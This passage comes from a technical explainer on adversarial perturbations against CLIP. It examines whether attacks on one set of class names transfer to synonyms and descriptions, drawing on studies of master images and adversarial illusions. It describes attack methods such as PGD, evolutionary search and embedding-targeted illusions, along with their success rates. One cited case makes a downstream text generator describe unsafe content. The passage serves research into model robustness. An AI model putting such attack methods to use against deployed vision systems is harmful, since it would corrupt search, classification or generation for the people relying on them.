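| Baron and colleagues | Free-form descriptions | Bird species | 51.5% | 15.1% |
| Baron and colleagues | Short descriptions | Bird species | 51.5% | 3.7% |
| Baron and colleagues | Free-form descriptions | Dishes | 62.1% | 55.7% |

CLIP's accuracy seems to depend mostly on the class name in a description. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition* (2023) reports that removing class names from descriptions lowered CLIP's accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes. Changing the adjectives but keeping the names lowered it by about 4 points at most.

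CLIP is also weak at details like antlers. Baron and colleagues gave it six descriptions of a bird that differed in one attribute, such as wing colour, and it picked the right one 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

These tests are harder than Fort's, because telling 200 bird species apart takes finer detail than telling a deer from a truck. CLIP surely does better on his ten classes than on the birds. Even so, the tests suggest that the weaker transfer he saw may come from the descriptions. The perturbed airplane may look as much like a deer to CLIP as a real deer does, with both matching the description poorly. Alternatively, the perturbation may depend in part on the word "deer". Classifying unaltered images of deer with the same descriptions would help to distinguish these explanations, but Fort does not report that test.

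### How many hits are luck

If CLIP classified perturbed images at random, it would choose the target class 50% of the time with two classes, 10% with ten, and 0.1% with 1,000. A transfer rate of 55% is therefore only slightly above chance with two classes, but far above it with 1,000.

Short lists are also easier because even a mediocre class name is enough to distinguish the right class from a few alternatives. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) tested a large CLIP model on four datasets with two candidate classes per image, and accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.9%. Transfer rates from lists of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

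One divided by the number of classes is only a first estimate of the chance level, because some names get higher similarity scores from CLIP on average. Ge and colleagues found that "fig" has the highest average similarity of all 1,000 ImageNet names, perhaps because "fig." is short for "figure" in so many captions. The chance level also depends on what the names or descriptions mean. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so if a long description conveyed only that the class is an animal, an airplane perturbed towards "deer" would still be classified as a deer about one time in six, rather than one in ten.

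A better baseline comes from the attack itself. Take the same photos, aim the attack at other classes, and count how often CLIP still chooses class l with list B. Call this share c. If a fraction q of the perturbations truly transfer and the rest hit the target at the rate c, the observed rate is T = q + (1 − q)c, which gives

q = (T − c) / (1 − c)

The test should compare the perturbed image's similarity with "hound" against its similarity with the other class names, not just check that its similarity with "hound" is high. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes single images that match many class names better than nearly all real photos of those classes do, and that also score highly on names nobody had targeted. Such an image would pass the simpler check for almost any word.

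### The margin reached with the old names

An attack can stop as soon as CLIP's answer changes, or continue until CLIP is almost certain. Both count as successes with list A, but they are not equally likely to survive a change of names. The margin over a rival class k is the lead of the target in cosine similarity:

mₖ = s(x′, aₗ) − s(x′, aₖ)

Let gₖ be the increase in class k's similarity when bₖ replaces aₖ. The lead over rival k becomes mₖ + gₗ − gₖ with list B, and the perturbation transfers only if this lead is positive for every rival.

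At CLIP's temperature, and with a single serious rival, a target probability of 80% corresponds to a similarity lead of 0.014, 90% to 0.022, and 99% to 0.046. Suppose that replacing "dog" with "hound" lowers the target's similarity by 0.02 (an invented but plausible figure) and that the rival's name stays the same. The attack that stopped at 80% then fails, with "hound" at 35%. The attack that reached 90% barely succeeds, with "hound" at 55%, and the one that reached 99% still succeeds, with "hound" at 93%.

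Fort could run each attack for as long as he liked, which may explain part of the transfer he saw. Two experimenters with the same model, photos and names could report very different transfer rates if one ran the attack for longer. Recording the margin for every image, or fixing the perturbation budget and the number of steps, lets readers compare the results fairly.

### A worked example with invented numbers

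Suppose an experimenter attacks photos from ten classes, targeting the wrong class that CLIP ranks highest for each photo. With list A, 1,000 of the attacks succeed. With list B, CLIP gives the target's new name to 700 of those 1,000 perturbed images, so the raw transfer rate is 70%.

The experimenter then classifies the unaltered photos and finds that CLIP misclassifies 200 of them with at least one of the lists. Of these 200 photos, 180 are among the 700 apparent transfers. The proportion is high because the target was already the runner-up, and in many cases the new names alone had moved it into first place. Excluding the 200 photos, 520 of 800 perturbations transfer, or 65%.

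To measure the chance rate c, the experimenter attacks the same 800 photos again, aiming at other classes. With list B, CLIP classifies 100 of them as the original target, so c is 12.5% and q = (0.65 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 60%.

Finally, the experimenter splits the 800 images into two halves by their margin with list A, and assumes the same chance level for both.

| Images counted | Number | Transfers | Rate | Rate corrected for chance |
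|---|---|---|---|---|
| All successful attacks | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | not calculated |
| Original correct with both lists | 800 | 520 | 65% | 60% |
| Of these, larger margin | 400 | 340 | 85% | 83% |
| Of these, smaller margin | 400 | 180 | 45% | 37% |

With the same model and the same two lists, an experimenter might have reported about 37% by stopping every attack early, or 83% by pushing every image further.

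If list B consists of descriptions, and CLIP can use them to recognise only 80% of real photos of the target classes, then the best transfer rate one could expect is about 80%, and 65% is much closer to the maximum than it looks.

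## Why a perturbation aimed at one name also reaches its synonyms

Suppose an attacker has altered a photo of a cat so that CLIP chooses "dog" over "cat", and someone then replaces these names with "hound" and "kitty". The image embedding doesn't change. "Dog" and "cat" define one direction in the embedding space, and "hound" and "kitty" define another. The angle between these directions, which depends only on the text encoder, largely determines whether CLIP still misclassifies the photo.

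### The condition for transfer

As before, u is the image embedding and v(t) the embedding of text t, both of length one. The two pairs of names give two difference vectors:

d_A = v("dog") − v("cat")

d_B = v("hound") − v("kitty")

CLIP scores "dog" higher than the competing name when the margin u · d_A is positive, and after the classes are renamed, it scores "hound" higher when u · d_B is positive.

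The most direct attack shifts u along d_A. Write |Δu| for the length of the shift. The first margin rises by |Δu| · |d_A|, and the second changes by |Δu| · |d_B| · ρ, where

ρ = (d_A · d_B) / (|d_A| · |d_B|)

is the cosine of the angle between the two difference vectors. The perturbation therefore transfers if

u · d_B + |Δu| · |d_B| · ρ > 0

with u taken before the attack. Scaling the shifted embedding back to length one divides both margins by the same positive number, so it cannot change either answer.

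In an example with invented numbers, both difference vectors have length 0.6, the shift has length 0.3, and the photo is initially classified as a cat under both pairs of names.

| Margin | Before the attack | After, if ρ = 0.6 | After, if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" over "cat" | −0.06 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| "hound" over "kitty" | −0.05 | +0.058 | −0.014 |

The attack on the old names is equally successful in both cases, but it transfers to the new names only in the first. The threshold for transfer is ρ = 0.28, and doubling the length of the shift would lower it to 0.14.

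Real attacks also move the embedding in other directions, because they can only change pixels. One can split the actual shift into a part along d_A and a remainder e at right angles to it. The second margin then changes by

ρ · (|d_B| / |d_A|) · (gain in the first margin) + e · d_B

For a given gain in the first margin, the first term depends only on the text encoder. The second term depends on what else the perturbation did to the image embedding. If it also moved the embedding towards something that real dogs have in common, and "hound" captures this better than "dog", the remainder helps the attack transfer. In the example with ρ = 0.2, a contribution of 0.02 from the remainder would be enough to make the failed attack transfer.

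### Measured similarities between synonyms

Multiplying out the two differences shows what makes ρ large:

d_A · d_B = v("dog") · v("hound") + v("cat") · v("kitty") − v("dog") · v("kitty") − v("cat") · v("hound")

The synonyms have to be closer to each other than to the names of the other class. A high similarity between "dog" and "hound" is not enough, because nearly all texts have fairly high similarities in CLIP. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 image captions with CLIP's text encoder and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between them, although most pairs of captions describe unrelated scenes. Other text encoders also give high similarities. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), E5 gives a similarity of at least 0.8 to 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard test. What all text embeddings have in common cancels out in d_A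 and d_B, so it adds nothing to ρ.

Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, a study of how to remove concepts from image generators, list the similarity of many words to "dog" in CLIP's text space. Some of them are surprising:

| Word | Cosine similarity to "dog" |
|---|---|
| pooch | 0.917 |
| cat | 0.912 |
| pig | 0.891 |
| wolf | 0.873 |
| service dog | 0.858 |
| hound | 0.838 |
| jackal | 0.776 |

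"Cat" is closer to "dog" than "hound" is, perhaps because people write similar captions about cats and dogs, while "hound" is rarer and suggests particular breeds. The distance between "dog" and "cat" is 0.42, so the length of 0.6 in the worked example is somewhat high. At the measured distance, the attack would need a shift of 0.43 instead of 0.3 to gain the same margin.

To calculate ρ, we also need the similarities between the other words. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (Deka, Sethi and Ali, 2026) gives all the pairwise similarities for six descriptions of people, using CLIP ViT-B/32. "A person" and "a human" have a similarity of 0.94, and each has a similarity of 0.90 with "a woman". Suppose list A contains "a person" and "a woman", and list B changes only "a person" to "a human". Then d_A · d_B is 0.94 + 1 − 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.14, and both difference vectors have a squared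 length of 0.20, so ρ is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70.

The unchanged name accounts for much of this. If list B also replaced "a woman" with a synonym at a similarity of 0.94, and the similarities between the classes stayed at 0.90, ρ would fall to 0.40. These figures are rough because the published similarities have only two decimals and small differences between them affect ρ. But they suggest that an error should survive more easily when one class is renamed than when all of them are.

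Research on analogies comes closest to measuring ρ on a large scale. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, define "A is to B as C is to D" as v(A) − v(B) = v(C) − v(D). If "dog is to cat as hound is to kitty" held exactly, d_A and d_B would be equal and ρ would be 1. They tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". For each, they calculated where the fourth concept should lie and checked whether that concept was among the ten, out of 746, nearest to the calculated point.

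All the text models passed this test more than 75% of the time, though CLIP's text encoders did worst. The same analogies mostly failed for images. When Gideoni and colleagues represented each concept by the average embedding of several photographs, every image model scored below 45%. These scores do not give a value for ρ, because a top-ten hit is a loose criterion and the analogies connect different things rather than synonyms. But they suggest that difference vectors carry over fairly well from one pair of words to another, and that the direction from "cat" to "dog" between text embeddings may differ from the direction from cat photos to dog photos.

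### Close synonyms can still change the answer

CLIP can make different choices for two very similar texts, because the starting margin also matters. Deka and colleagues used an object detector to find the people in 263 photographs, then had CLIP pick the person who best matched each description. The picks differed in 17% of the photographs for "a person" and "a human", and in 39% for "people" and "a pedestrian", which have a similarity of 0.84. Across all 15 pairs of descriptions, text similarity explained only 34% of the variation in how often the picks differed.

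In this test CLIP compares several image regions with one text, whereas in classification it compares one image with several texts, but the arithmetic is similar. All the candidate regions showed people, so many of them must have had nearly equal scores, and a slight change in the text was enough to reverse their order. Such a change is much less likely to alter the predicted class of a perturbed image when that class leads by a large margin.

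Searches through large image collections involve many near-ties too. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ranked about a million video frames by their similarity to each of 190 queries, then reworded the queries. Paraphrases and synonyms left very little overlap between the old and new top results. The ranking generally changed more when a rewording moved the text embedding further, but even adding a full stop changed it somewhat. Paraphrases affected one model, whose text encoder is a large language model, less than the standard ones.

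CLIP can also be sensitive to longer rewordings. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024) gives an example in which CLIP's search results changed greatly when "a remote control" was replaced with "a controller for a television that is wirelessly operated". The longer phrase resembles the long descriptions in Fort's experiment.

Some texts are farther apart in embedding space than the pictures they describe. *S³* (2024) gives an example in which two nearly identical pictures have embeddings 0.02 apart, while the embeddings of their texts, one about baseball and the other about softball, are 0.30 apart.

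### How much transfer the text encoder produces by itself

The formula for the second margin applies to any embedding that favours "dog", including one that has nothing to do with dogs. Take a random point on the sphere of all possible embeddings, subject only to the condition that its margin for "dog" over "cat" is m. Its margin for "hound" over "kitty" is then, on average,

ρ · (|d_B| / |d_A|) · m

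which is positive whenever ρ is. The random part of the embedding adds some scatter, but in 512 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so the scatter is small. With difference vectors of length 0.6, its standard deviation is between 0.02 and 0.03. The table shows how often such random embeddings would favour "hound".

| Margin for "dog" | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
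|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 0.12 | 50% | 83% | over 99.9% |

These embeddings do not come from pictures, so they contain no image features. We know only that they lie on the "dog" side of one boundary. Yet with ρ at 0.6 and a comfortable margin, almost all of them pass the relabelling test. A high transfer rate between close synonyms is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation has given an image the features of a dog, because the text encoder would produce much of that transfer even without those features.

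The percentages are for two classes. They would be lower with more classes, because "hound" would have to score higher than every other class name. Real image embeddings also occupy only a small part of the sphere, so random points on the whole sphere are a crude approximation of them.

A perturbed photo of a cat is less likely to transfer than a random embedding with the same margin for "dog", because it starts with evidence for "kitty" that a shift along d_A does not remove. In the worked example with ρ = 0.2, the photo ended with a margin of 0.12 for "dog" and still failed to transfer, although 83% of random embeddings with that margin would favour "hound". Transfer at a low ρ is therefore more informative than transfer at a high one, because the text encoder contributes less to it and the photo's original content makes it harder.

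### The modality gap

Whether an attack survives a change of class names depends heavily on the margin it reaches with the old names. An attack can move an image embedding much closer to a text embedding than photographs ever get, because CLIP embeds images and texts in separate regions.

Liang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap, where a "modality" is a type of data, such as images or text. In CLIP, images and texts lie in different regions of the shared space, and the centres of these regions are 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius one. *LaT* (2022) reports that an image and a text with the same meaning are less similar in CLIP than two images, or two texts, with different meanings. For example, a photo of a dog is closer to a photo of an apple than to the word "dog".

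This does not stop CLIP from classifying images, because only the differences between similarities matter. The same is true in training, where the loss depends on how much more similar an image is to its own caption than to the other captions, not on whether that similarity reaches 1. Similarities are multiplied by 100, so if the right caption's similarity is 0.1 higher than another caption's, the right caption is about 22,000 times as likely. Once matching pairs score about 0.3 and other pairs score clearly less, further training does little to bring the matching pairs closer.

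Researchers disagree about why the gap arises. Liang and colleagues found that even an untrained network puts all its outputs into a narrow cone, and that different random starting weights give different cones. The image and text embeddings therefore start apart, and contrastive training keeps them apart. To test this, they trained one small model from the usual random start and another after rotating its text embeddings to overlap with its image embeddings. The gap went from 1.19 to 1.30 in the first model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the second. Training therefore created a gap even when the embeddings started out overlapping, but the final gap was larger when they started apart.

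Later work attributes the gap more to training. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) still finds a gap after removing the effects of random initialization and other suspected causes, and proposes the name "contrastive gap". *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) also finds that a gap emerges when training starts without one. It traces the gap to a few of the embedding's dimensions and reports evidence that the contrastive loss can narrow it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that a mechanistic explanation is still missing.

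The gap is also more than a constant offset. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), the distance between the two centres accounts for most of the gap but not all of the mismatch between images and texts. Gideoni and colleagues used CLIP's encoders to compare the similarity of two images with the similarity of their captions, and found that the two values typically differed by about 0.15.

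### Images that match a text better than any photograph

Training constrains the image encoder only on pictures like those in the training data. An attacker can choose any pixel values, and some choices produce embeddings outside the region where the embeddings of photographs lie. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* proposes that this is why artificial images can match a text better than real ones do.

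In the study, each of ten famous paintings had a similarity of between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title. A single image that the researchers computed from random noise scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. When they started from an existing picture and limited the change to 15/255, the result still scored between 0.45 and 0.49 with every title. To a person it resembled the original picture, apart from some visible artefacts, but the perturbation had moved its embedding far from the original's, to a cosine similarity of 0.29.

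An image embedding can have a high similarity with "dog" and still have only a small lead over "cat". If it coincided exactly with the text embedding of "dog", its similarity with "dog" would be 1, but by Xue and colleagues' figures its similarity with "cat" would be 0.912, a lead of only 0.088. The largest possible lead is 0.42, the length of d_A, which an embedding reaches by pointing along the difference between the two names' embeddings. Moving an image embedding across the gap towards the text embeddings mostly raises its similarity with all texts together.

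### Adversarial illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, studied attacks that alter an image so that its embedding is as close as possible to that of any text the attacker chooses. They call the altered image an "illusion". Their main tests used ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that extend CLIP's approach to sound and other types of data. ImageBind's image encoder starts from CLIP's.

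The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the image and the target text, and PGD lowers it over 7,500 steps. Zhang and colleagues paired 100 ImageNet photos with randomly chosen wrong labels and obtained these results for ImageBind:

| Image and text | Budget | Average similarity | Images given that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo, its own label | none | 0.29 | 67% |
| Original photo, target label | none | 0.09 | 0% |
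| Perturbed photo, target label | 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% |
| Perturbed photo, target label | 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Perturbed photo, target label | 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% |

Even with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the perturbed photos matched the wrong label about twice as closely as ordinary photos match the right one. At the larger budgets researchers commonly use, the attack on zero-shot classification succeeded more than 99% of the time on both models.

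The loss includes neither the other class names nor the task. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the image will be used for. A typical system turns the image into an embedding, then passes it to a second stage, which might classify it, search with it or generate something from it. An attack on the embedding affects every second stage that relies on it, including ones built later.

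They tested this with two generators, one that makes new pictures from ImageBind embeddings and one that writes text. A separate image classifier gave the attacker's target label to 64% of the pictures generated from illusions, while only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photos received the right label. The same classifier gave 77% of the illusions themselves their original label and none of them the target label. After an attack towards "A criminal with a gun", about two thirds of the text generator's answers described something unsafe, compared with none for the original images.

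An illusion that matches one name almost perfectly can fail to transfer to a synonym, depending on the loss, although the argument seems to predict that it will transfer because replacing a list of class names is a small change of task. At a similarity of 0.96, the image embedding nearly coincides with the target's text embedding, so CLIP will tend to choose whichever new name is closest to the old one in text space. If the illusion is aimed at "dog" and the new list contains "hound" and "cat", that name is "cat", whose similarity to "dog" is 0.912, against 0.838 for "hound". An attack along v("dog") − v("cat") would behave differently because it also moves away from "cat". The similarities between names are for single words, and a template could change them.

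The filter that Parashar and colleagues use to select synonyms does not rule this out. It checks whether "hound" is closer to "dog" than to "cat", but whether an illusion transfers depends on whether "dog" is closer to "hound" than to "cat", and one can be true without the other.

Editing also affects illusions differently from real photos of the target. When Zhang and colleagues mirrored images from left to right, the ImageBind embeddings of ordinary photos had an average similarity of 0.97 to their embeddings before mirroring, compared with 0.40 for illusions. Saving the illusions as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, though an attacker who allowed for JPEG compression in advance still succeeded 88% of the time.

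*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar et al., 2025) examined illusions from this study and found that their embeddings had a similarity of only 0.11 with those of the original photos. Passing the illusions through a network that compresses and reconstructs images raised this to 0.82 and lowered their similarity with the target from 0.72 to 0.12. The evidence for the target is therefore in fine patterns that such processing removes, while a real dog is still recognizable after mirroring or compression. However, this fragility is in how the image carries the signal, and the patterns could still produce an embedding much like that of a real dog.

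Whether an illusion works can also depend on the type of image encoder. Zhang and colleagues made illusions with an OpenCLIP Vision Transformer that always fooled ImageBind, which has a related encoder, but never fooled an OpenCLIP model built on ResNet-50, an older kind of image network. Illusions optimised against the two OpenCLIP models together fooled both every time. An attacked image can therefore match the target in one encoder without matching it in a different one.

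### Separating the text encoder's share from the image's

To find out what a perturbation adds beyond the effect of the text encoder, an experimenter can compare three groups of embeddings that all have the same margin for "dog" over "cat":

1. Photos of cats after an attack towards "dog", stopped when the margin reaches a fixed value.
2. Unaltered photos of dogs with that margin.
3. Random embeddings with the average and spread of real image embeddings, which the experimenter shifts along d_A until they reach that margin.

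The experimenter then replaces the names with "hound" and "kitty" and counts how many in each group CLIP classifies as "hound".

Matching the margins is essential because an attack can give a photo a much larger margin than ordinary dog photos have. The attack therefore has to stop early enough that some real photos have the same margin.

Suppose that 95% of the dog photos and 70% of the random embeddings are classified as "hound" (invented figures). If 71% of the perturbed cat photos are too, the text encoder could account for nearly all of the transfer. If 94% are, the perturbation has probably also moved the image embedding in directions that real dog photos share. A result below 70% would suggest that the original cat content still makes "hound" less likely.

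One can also measure the image encoder's contribution for each photo. The first step is to shift the embedding of the original cat photo along d_A, without changing any pixels, until its margin for "dog" equals that of the perturbed photo. The shifted embedding's margin for "hound" is the one the text encoder predicts. The perturbed photo's actual margin for "hound" minus this predicted margin is e · d_B, apart from a small correction for rescaling. This term is the effect of all the other directions in which the attack moved the embedding.

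Repeating the test with many pairs of synonyms provides a further check, because ρ varies from pair to pair. If the text encoder alone is responsible, transfer should rise with ρ and fall to the level of the random embeddings, or below it, as ρ approaches zero. If perturbed photos still transfer much more often than random embeddings when ρ is close to zero, the image encoder must be responsible for the difference. Fort's experiment included none of these comparisons, so we cannot tell from his examples how much of the transfer came from each encoder.

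## What later experiments found for related names and longer descriptions

Later experiments measured parts of the question that Fort answered with examples. Their results appear to disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted. In one experiment, images optimised for 25 ImageNet class names also scored highly with most of the other 975 names. In another, perturbations that always lowered a photo's score with one template often did not lower its score with a fuller description of the same animal.

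### Images that match many captions

The study that produced a single image matching ten painting titles, *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, also tested how such "master images" score with texts that played no part in making them. A master image has to match every caption on a list. For captions c₁ to cₙ, the search lowers the loss

L(x) = −minₖ s(x, cₖ)

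The minimum is the similarity between the image and the caption it currently matches worst, so each step optimizes that one similarity. Using an average instead could produce an image that matches a few captions very well and the rest badly.

The simplest of the researchers' three search methods starts from random noise and follows the gradient for 1,000 steps, with no limit on how much a pixel value can change. A person sees only noise in the result.

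An evolutionary search doesn't use gradients, so an attacker can run it without knowing the model's weights. In each round, it generates about 28 images and uses CLIP's scores to choose the next candidates. Searching over raw pixels this way would be impractical, so it searches over shorter codes, which a component of the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into images. The search ran for 50,000 rounds, or about 1.4 million images.

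The third method is PGD from an existing picture, with a budget of 15/255. This is nearly four times the usual budget for ImageNet, but the researchers got poor results with 10/255 or less.

In the main test, the researchers picked 25 ImageNet classes at random and used CLIP ViT-L/14 to make one master image with each method. For each class, they counted how many real photos of that class matched its name less well than the master image did.

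| Search method | Real photos outscored, 25 targeted classes | Real photos outscored, other 975 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from noise | 99.9% | 87.3% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.9% | 74.0% |
| PGD, 15/255 | 99.8% | 88.6% |

An image optimised for 25 names matched most of the other names better than most real photos of the named things did. The evolutionary search did worst, probably because it worked without gradients and could only produce images its decoder could generate. Master images also worked on BLIP and SigLIP, two models with related training methods.

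This is wide transfer, but it differs from the kind Fort tested. The master-image test compares CLIP's scores for several images against one name, as a search engine does, whereas Fort compared its scores for several names against one image. One master image can come first in a search for "goldfish" and again in a search for "violin", and the researchers warn that someone could use such images to disrupt or censor image search. But a classifier has to give the image a single name, and we can't tell from the percentages in the table which name that would be, or whether rewording the list of names would change it.

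### Related names and unrelated names

The researchers attribute the wide transfer to the many related classes in ImageNet. The class names come from WordNet, which arranges nouns in a tree, with "beagle" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". About 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a random choice of 25 classes will contain three breeds on average, and these could be enough for the attack to transfer to the other breeds.

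To test whether an adversarial image made for some class names also matches related ones, researchers collected narrower terms for the nouns "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". For each noun, they used projected gradient descent (PGD) to make an image that matched half of the terms, then measured its similarity to the other half. With a few exceptions, the scores for the held-out terms were only slightly lower than those for the targeted terms, and sometimes equal to them.

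An image optimised for some breeds of dog therefore also matches other breeds. But the researchers base this conclusion on comparisons within each noun. An image that matched every text equally well would pass the same test, so the test doesn't show that the match is specific to dogs.

Transfer limited to related names is stronger evidence of shared meaning than transfer that also reaches unrelated names. Suppose an image optimised for "beagle" and "poodle" has a similarity of 0.45 with "dalmatian". If its similarity with "cauliflower" and "motorcycle" is about 0.15, something about the image embedding is specific to dogs. If those similarities are also 0.45, the choice of targets didn't affect which names' scores rose.

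The geometry of CLIP's text embeddings makes the second case a real possibility. Write v̄ for the average of all text embeddings. The similarity of an image with a text t then splits into two parts:

s(x, t) = u(x) · v̄ + u(x) · [ v(t) − v̄ ]

The first part is the same for every text. Moving an image towards the centre of the text region raises this part, and so raises every score. It cancels out in classification, which depends only on the differences between the names' scores.

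This common part can be large. The squared length of an average of many unit vectors is roughly their average pairwise similarity. Liang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.51 between captions, so v̄ has a length of about 0.71. An image embedding that pointed exactly along v̄ would have an average similarity of 0.71 with captions of every kind, more than twice the 0.3 that a photo typically has with its own caption. Real images may not be able to reach that point, but a master image only has to get part of the way there.

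One of the study's own results supports this reading. The researchers also made images that targeted all 1,000 ImageNet names, and these still matched the names about as well as most real photos did, or better. The 1,000 classes share no meaning except that they are all things one can photograph. If an image can match all the names at once, then the names need not be related for an image optimised for 25 of them to score highly on the other 975.

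A small control in the test with paintings points the other way. Besides the ten titles, the researchers scored every image with the caption "Random noise image", which they had left out of the optimisation. The master image that PGD had made from an existing picture had a similarity of 0.22 with this caption, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for the real paintings. Its similarity with the ten titles was between 0.45 and 0.49, while a painting paired with the wrong title usually scores between 0.05 and 0.2. Similarity therefore rose by less than 0.1 for the unrelated caption and by about 0.3 for the titles. Most of the increase was specific to the titles, or at least to texts of that type, since all ten name a famous work and its artist. The control used only one caption, but it suggests that optimising a master image raises its scores with all texts, and raises them more with texts like the targets.

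### What happens when the modality gap narrows

Master images depend on the gap between image and text embeddings, which leaves room for an image to match a text better than any photograph does. The researchers tested this by narrowing the gap. They computed the centre of the image embeddings and the centre of the text embeddings on ImageNet, then shifted every image embedding a quarter of the way along the line from the image centre to the text centre, and every text embedding the same distance in the opposite direction. This halved the distance between the centres, an amount chosen to keep as much of the model's ordinary accuracy as possible.

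| Search method | Original model | Same image, narrowed gap | New image made for the narrowed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from noise | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |
| PGD, 15/255 | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |

The percentages are again the share of real photos that the master image outscores, for the 25 targeted classes. After the shift, the old images outscored very few of the photos they had outscored before. New images made with the shift in place outscored about half as many as the old ones originally had.

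A short calculation shows why the effect is so strong. Let g be the vector from the text centre to the image centre. The shift subtracts g/4 from each image embedding and adds g/4 to each text embedding, so that (before any rescaling to length one) the similarity becomes

(u − g/4) · (v + g/4) = u · v + (u · g)/4 − (v · g)/4 − |g|²/16

When CLIP ranks images for a single text, the last two terms are the same for every image, so the ranking depends only on the old similarity plus a quarter of u · g. The value of u · g is high for embeddings in the usual region of photographs and low for embeddings that have moved towards the texts. Narrowing the gap therefore raises the scores of images in the usual region relative to others, and the master images fell behind because they lie outside it.

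In classification, CLIP ranks texts for a single image, so terms without v are the same for every text and drop out. The shift then adds only −(v · g)/4, which depends on the class name. This may favour some names slightly over others, but the effect is the same for every image, perturbed or not. Narrowing the gap would therefore probably do little to restore the right label to Fort's airplane, even though it defeats an existing master image almost completely.

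### Perturbed animals under fuller descriptions

Zhang and colleagues provide the evidence against wide transfer in their 2026 work on semantic-aware fine-tuning. They used PGD on photos from six ImageNet animal classes to lower each photo's similarity with the template sentence for its true class. They then compared the true class's score before and after the attack under three measures.

- The ordinary CLIP score is the similarity between the whole image and "a photo of a {label}". The attack had lowered it for 100% of the images.
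- CuPL (customized prompts via language models) replaces the template with descriptions from a language model, which answers questions such as "What does a platypus look like?" The attack had lowered this score for 64.8% of the images.
- WCA (weighted visual-text cross alignment) uses descriptions of the same kind but compares them with crops from the image, each showing part of the scene, and combines the results into one weighted score. The attack had lowered this score for only 28.6%.

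The 100% is expected, because the attack minimised exactly that score. For the other two measures, the baseline is 50%, since a change with no systematic effect would lower a score about as often as it raised it. The 64.8% is modestly above that baseline. The 28.6% is well below it, so most of the perturbed photos matched their true class better than before. Zhang and colleagues remark that the attack somehow helped CLIP make more confident predictions on such images.

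They conclude that perturbations aimed at a single template often overfit to its wording. However, the text encoder alone would predict a very different result. If the attack had simply moved the image embedding straight away from the template sentence t, by an amount c, the similarity with a description d would have changed by

−c · v(t) · v(d)

This value is negative whenever the two texts have positive similarity. Even unrelated captions usually have positive similarity in CLIP, and here both texts describe the same animal and typically name it. If this account is right, the CuPL score should have fallen for almost every image.

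It rose for about a third of them, so the perturbations must have moved the image embeddings a long way in other directions too. The master images show how far PGD can move an embedding with a much larger budget. One from the ImageNet experiments had a similarity of only 0.29 with its starting picture, which corresponds to a shift of length 1.19. An attacker can only change pixels, and the image encoder turns that change into a shift that is partly in directions the attack didn't aim for, which can help or hurt the attack when the text is new.

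### Whether the 2026 result contradicts Fort

Fort found that CLIP classifies an airplane image perturbed towards "frog" as a "toad". Zhang and colleagues found that lowering a photo's score with one sentence often doesn't lower its score with another. Both findings can be true of the same model, and even the same images, because the studies used different attacks and counted different outcomes.

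| Experiment | The attack moves the image | What changes afterwards | What counts as transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Towards one chosen wrong class | All class names | CLIP chooses the target's new name |
| Master images | Towards many captions at once | The caption | The image outscores real photos |
| Zhang and colleagues | Away from the sentence for the true class | The description, and for WCA also the image | The true class's score falls |

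Counting falls in a score can miss a change of class. In this example with invented numbers, an attack has turned a photo of a cat into a "dog" for CLIP:

| Text | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a cat" | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Description of a cat | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Description of a dog | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The score for the cat description went up, so the image counts as unharmed in the 2026 comparison. But CLIP chooses the dog with both the descriptions and the template, so Fort would have counted the image as a successful transfer. Conversely, if every score falls by 0.05, all of them count as lowered even though CLIP's answer stays the same.

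The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of count. An attack that only lowers an image's similarity to "A photo of a cat" can succeed by making the image look less like a photo to CLIP, which may be easier than making it look less like a cat. Such a perturbation would lower the score of every class that uses the template, but would have little effect on a description that begins "A cat has". Fort's loss does not favor lowering all the scores together, because it depends on the differences between class names, and whatever the names have in common cancels out. Fort also used bare class names, so there was no template to exploit.

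This explanation is untested. Recording how the attacked photos score with the templates for unrelated classes could test it. If those scores fall about as much as the true class's score, the attack has mostly reduced the photos' match with the template wording.

Fort's attacks could also raise the target class's score far above the others before the names changed. An attack that only lowers the image's similarity to one sentence doesn't give any particular class such a lead.

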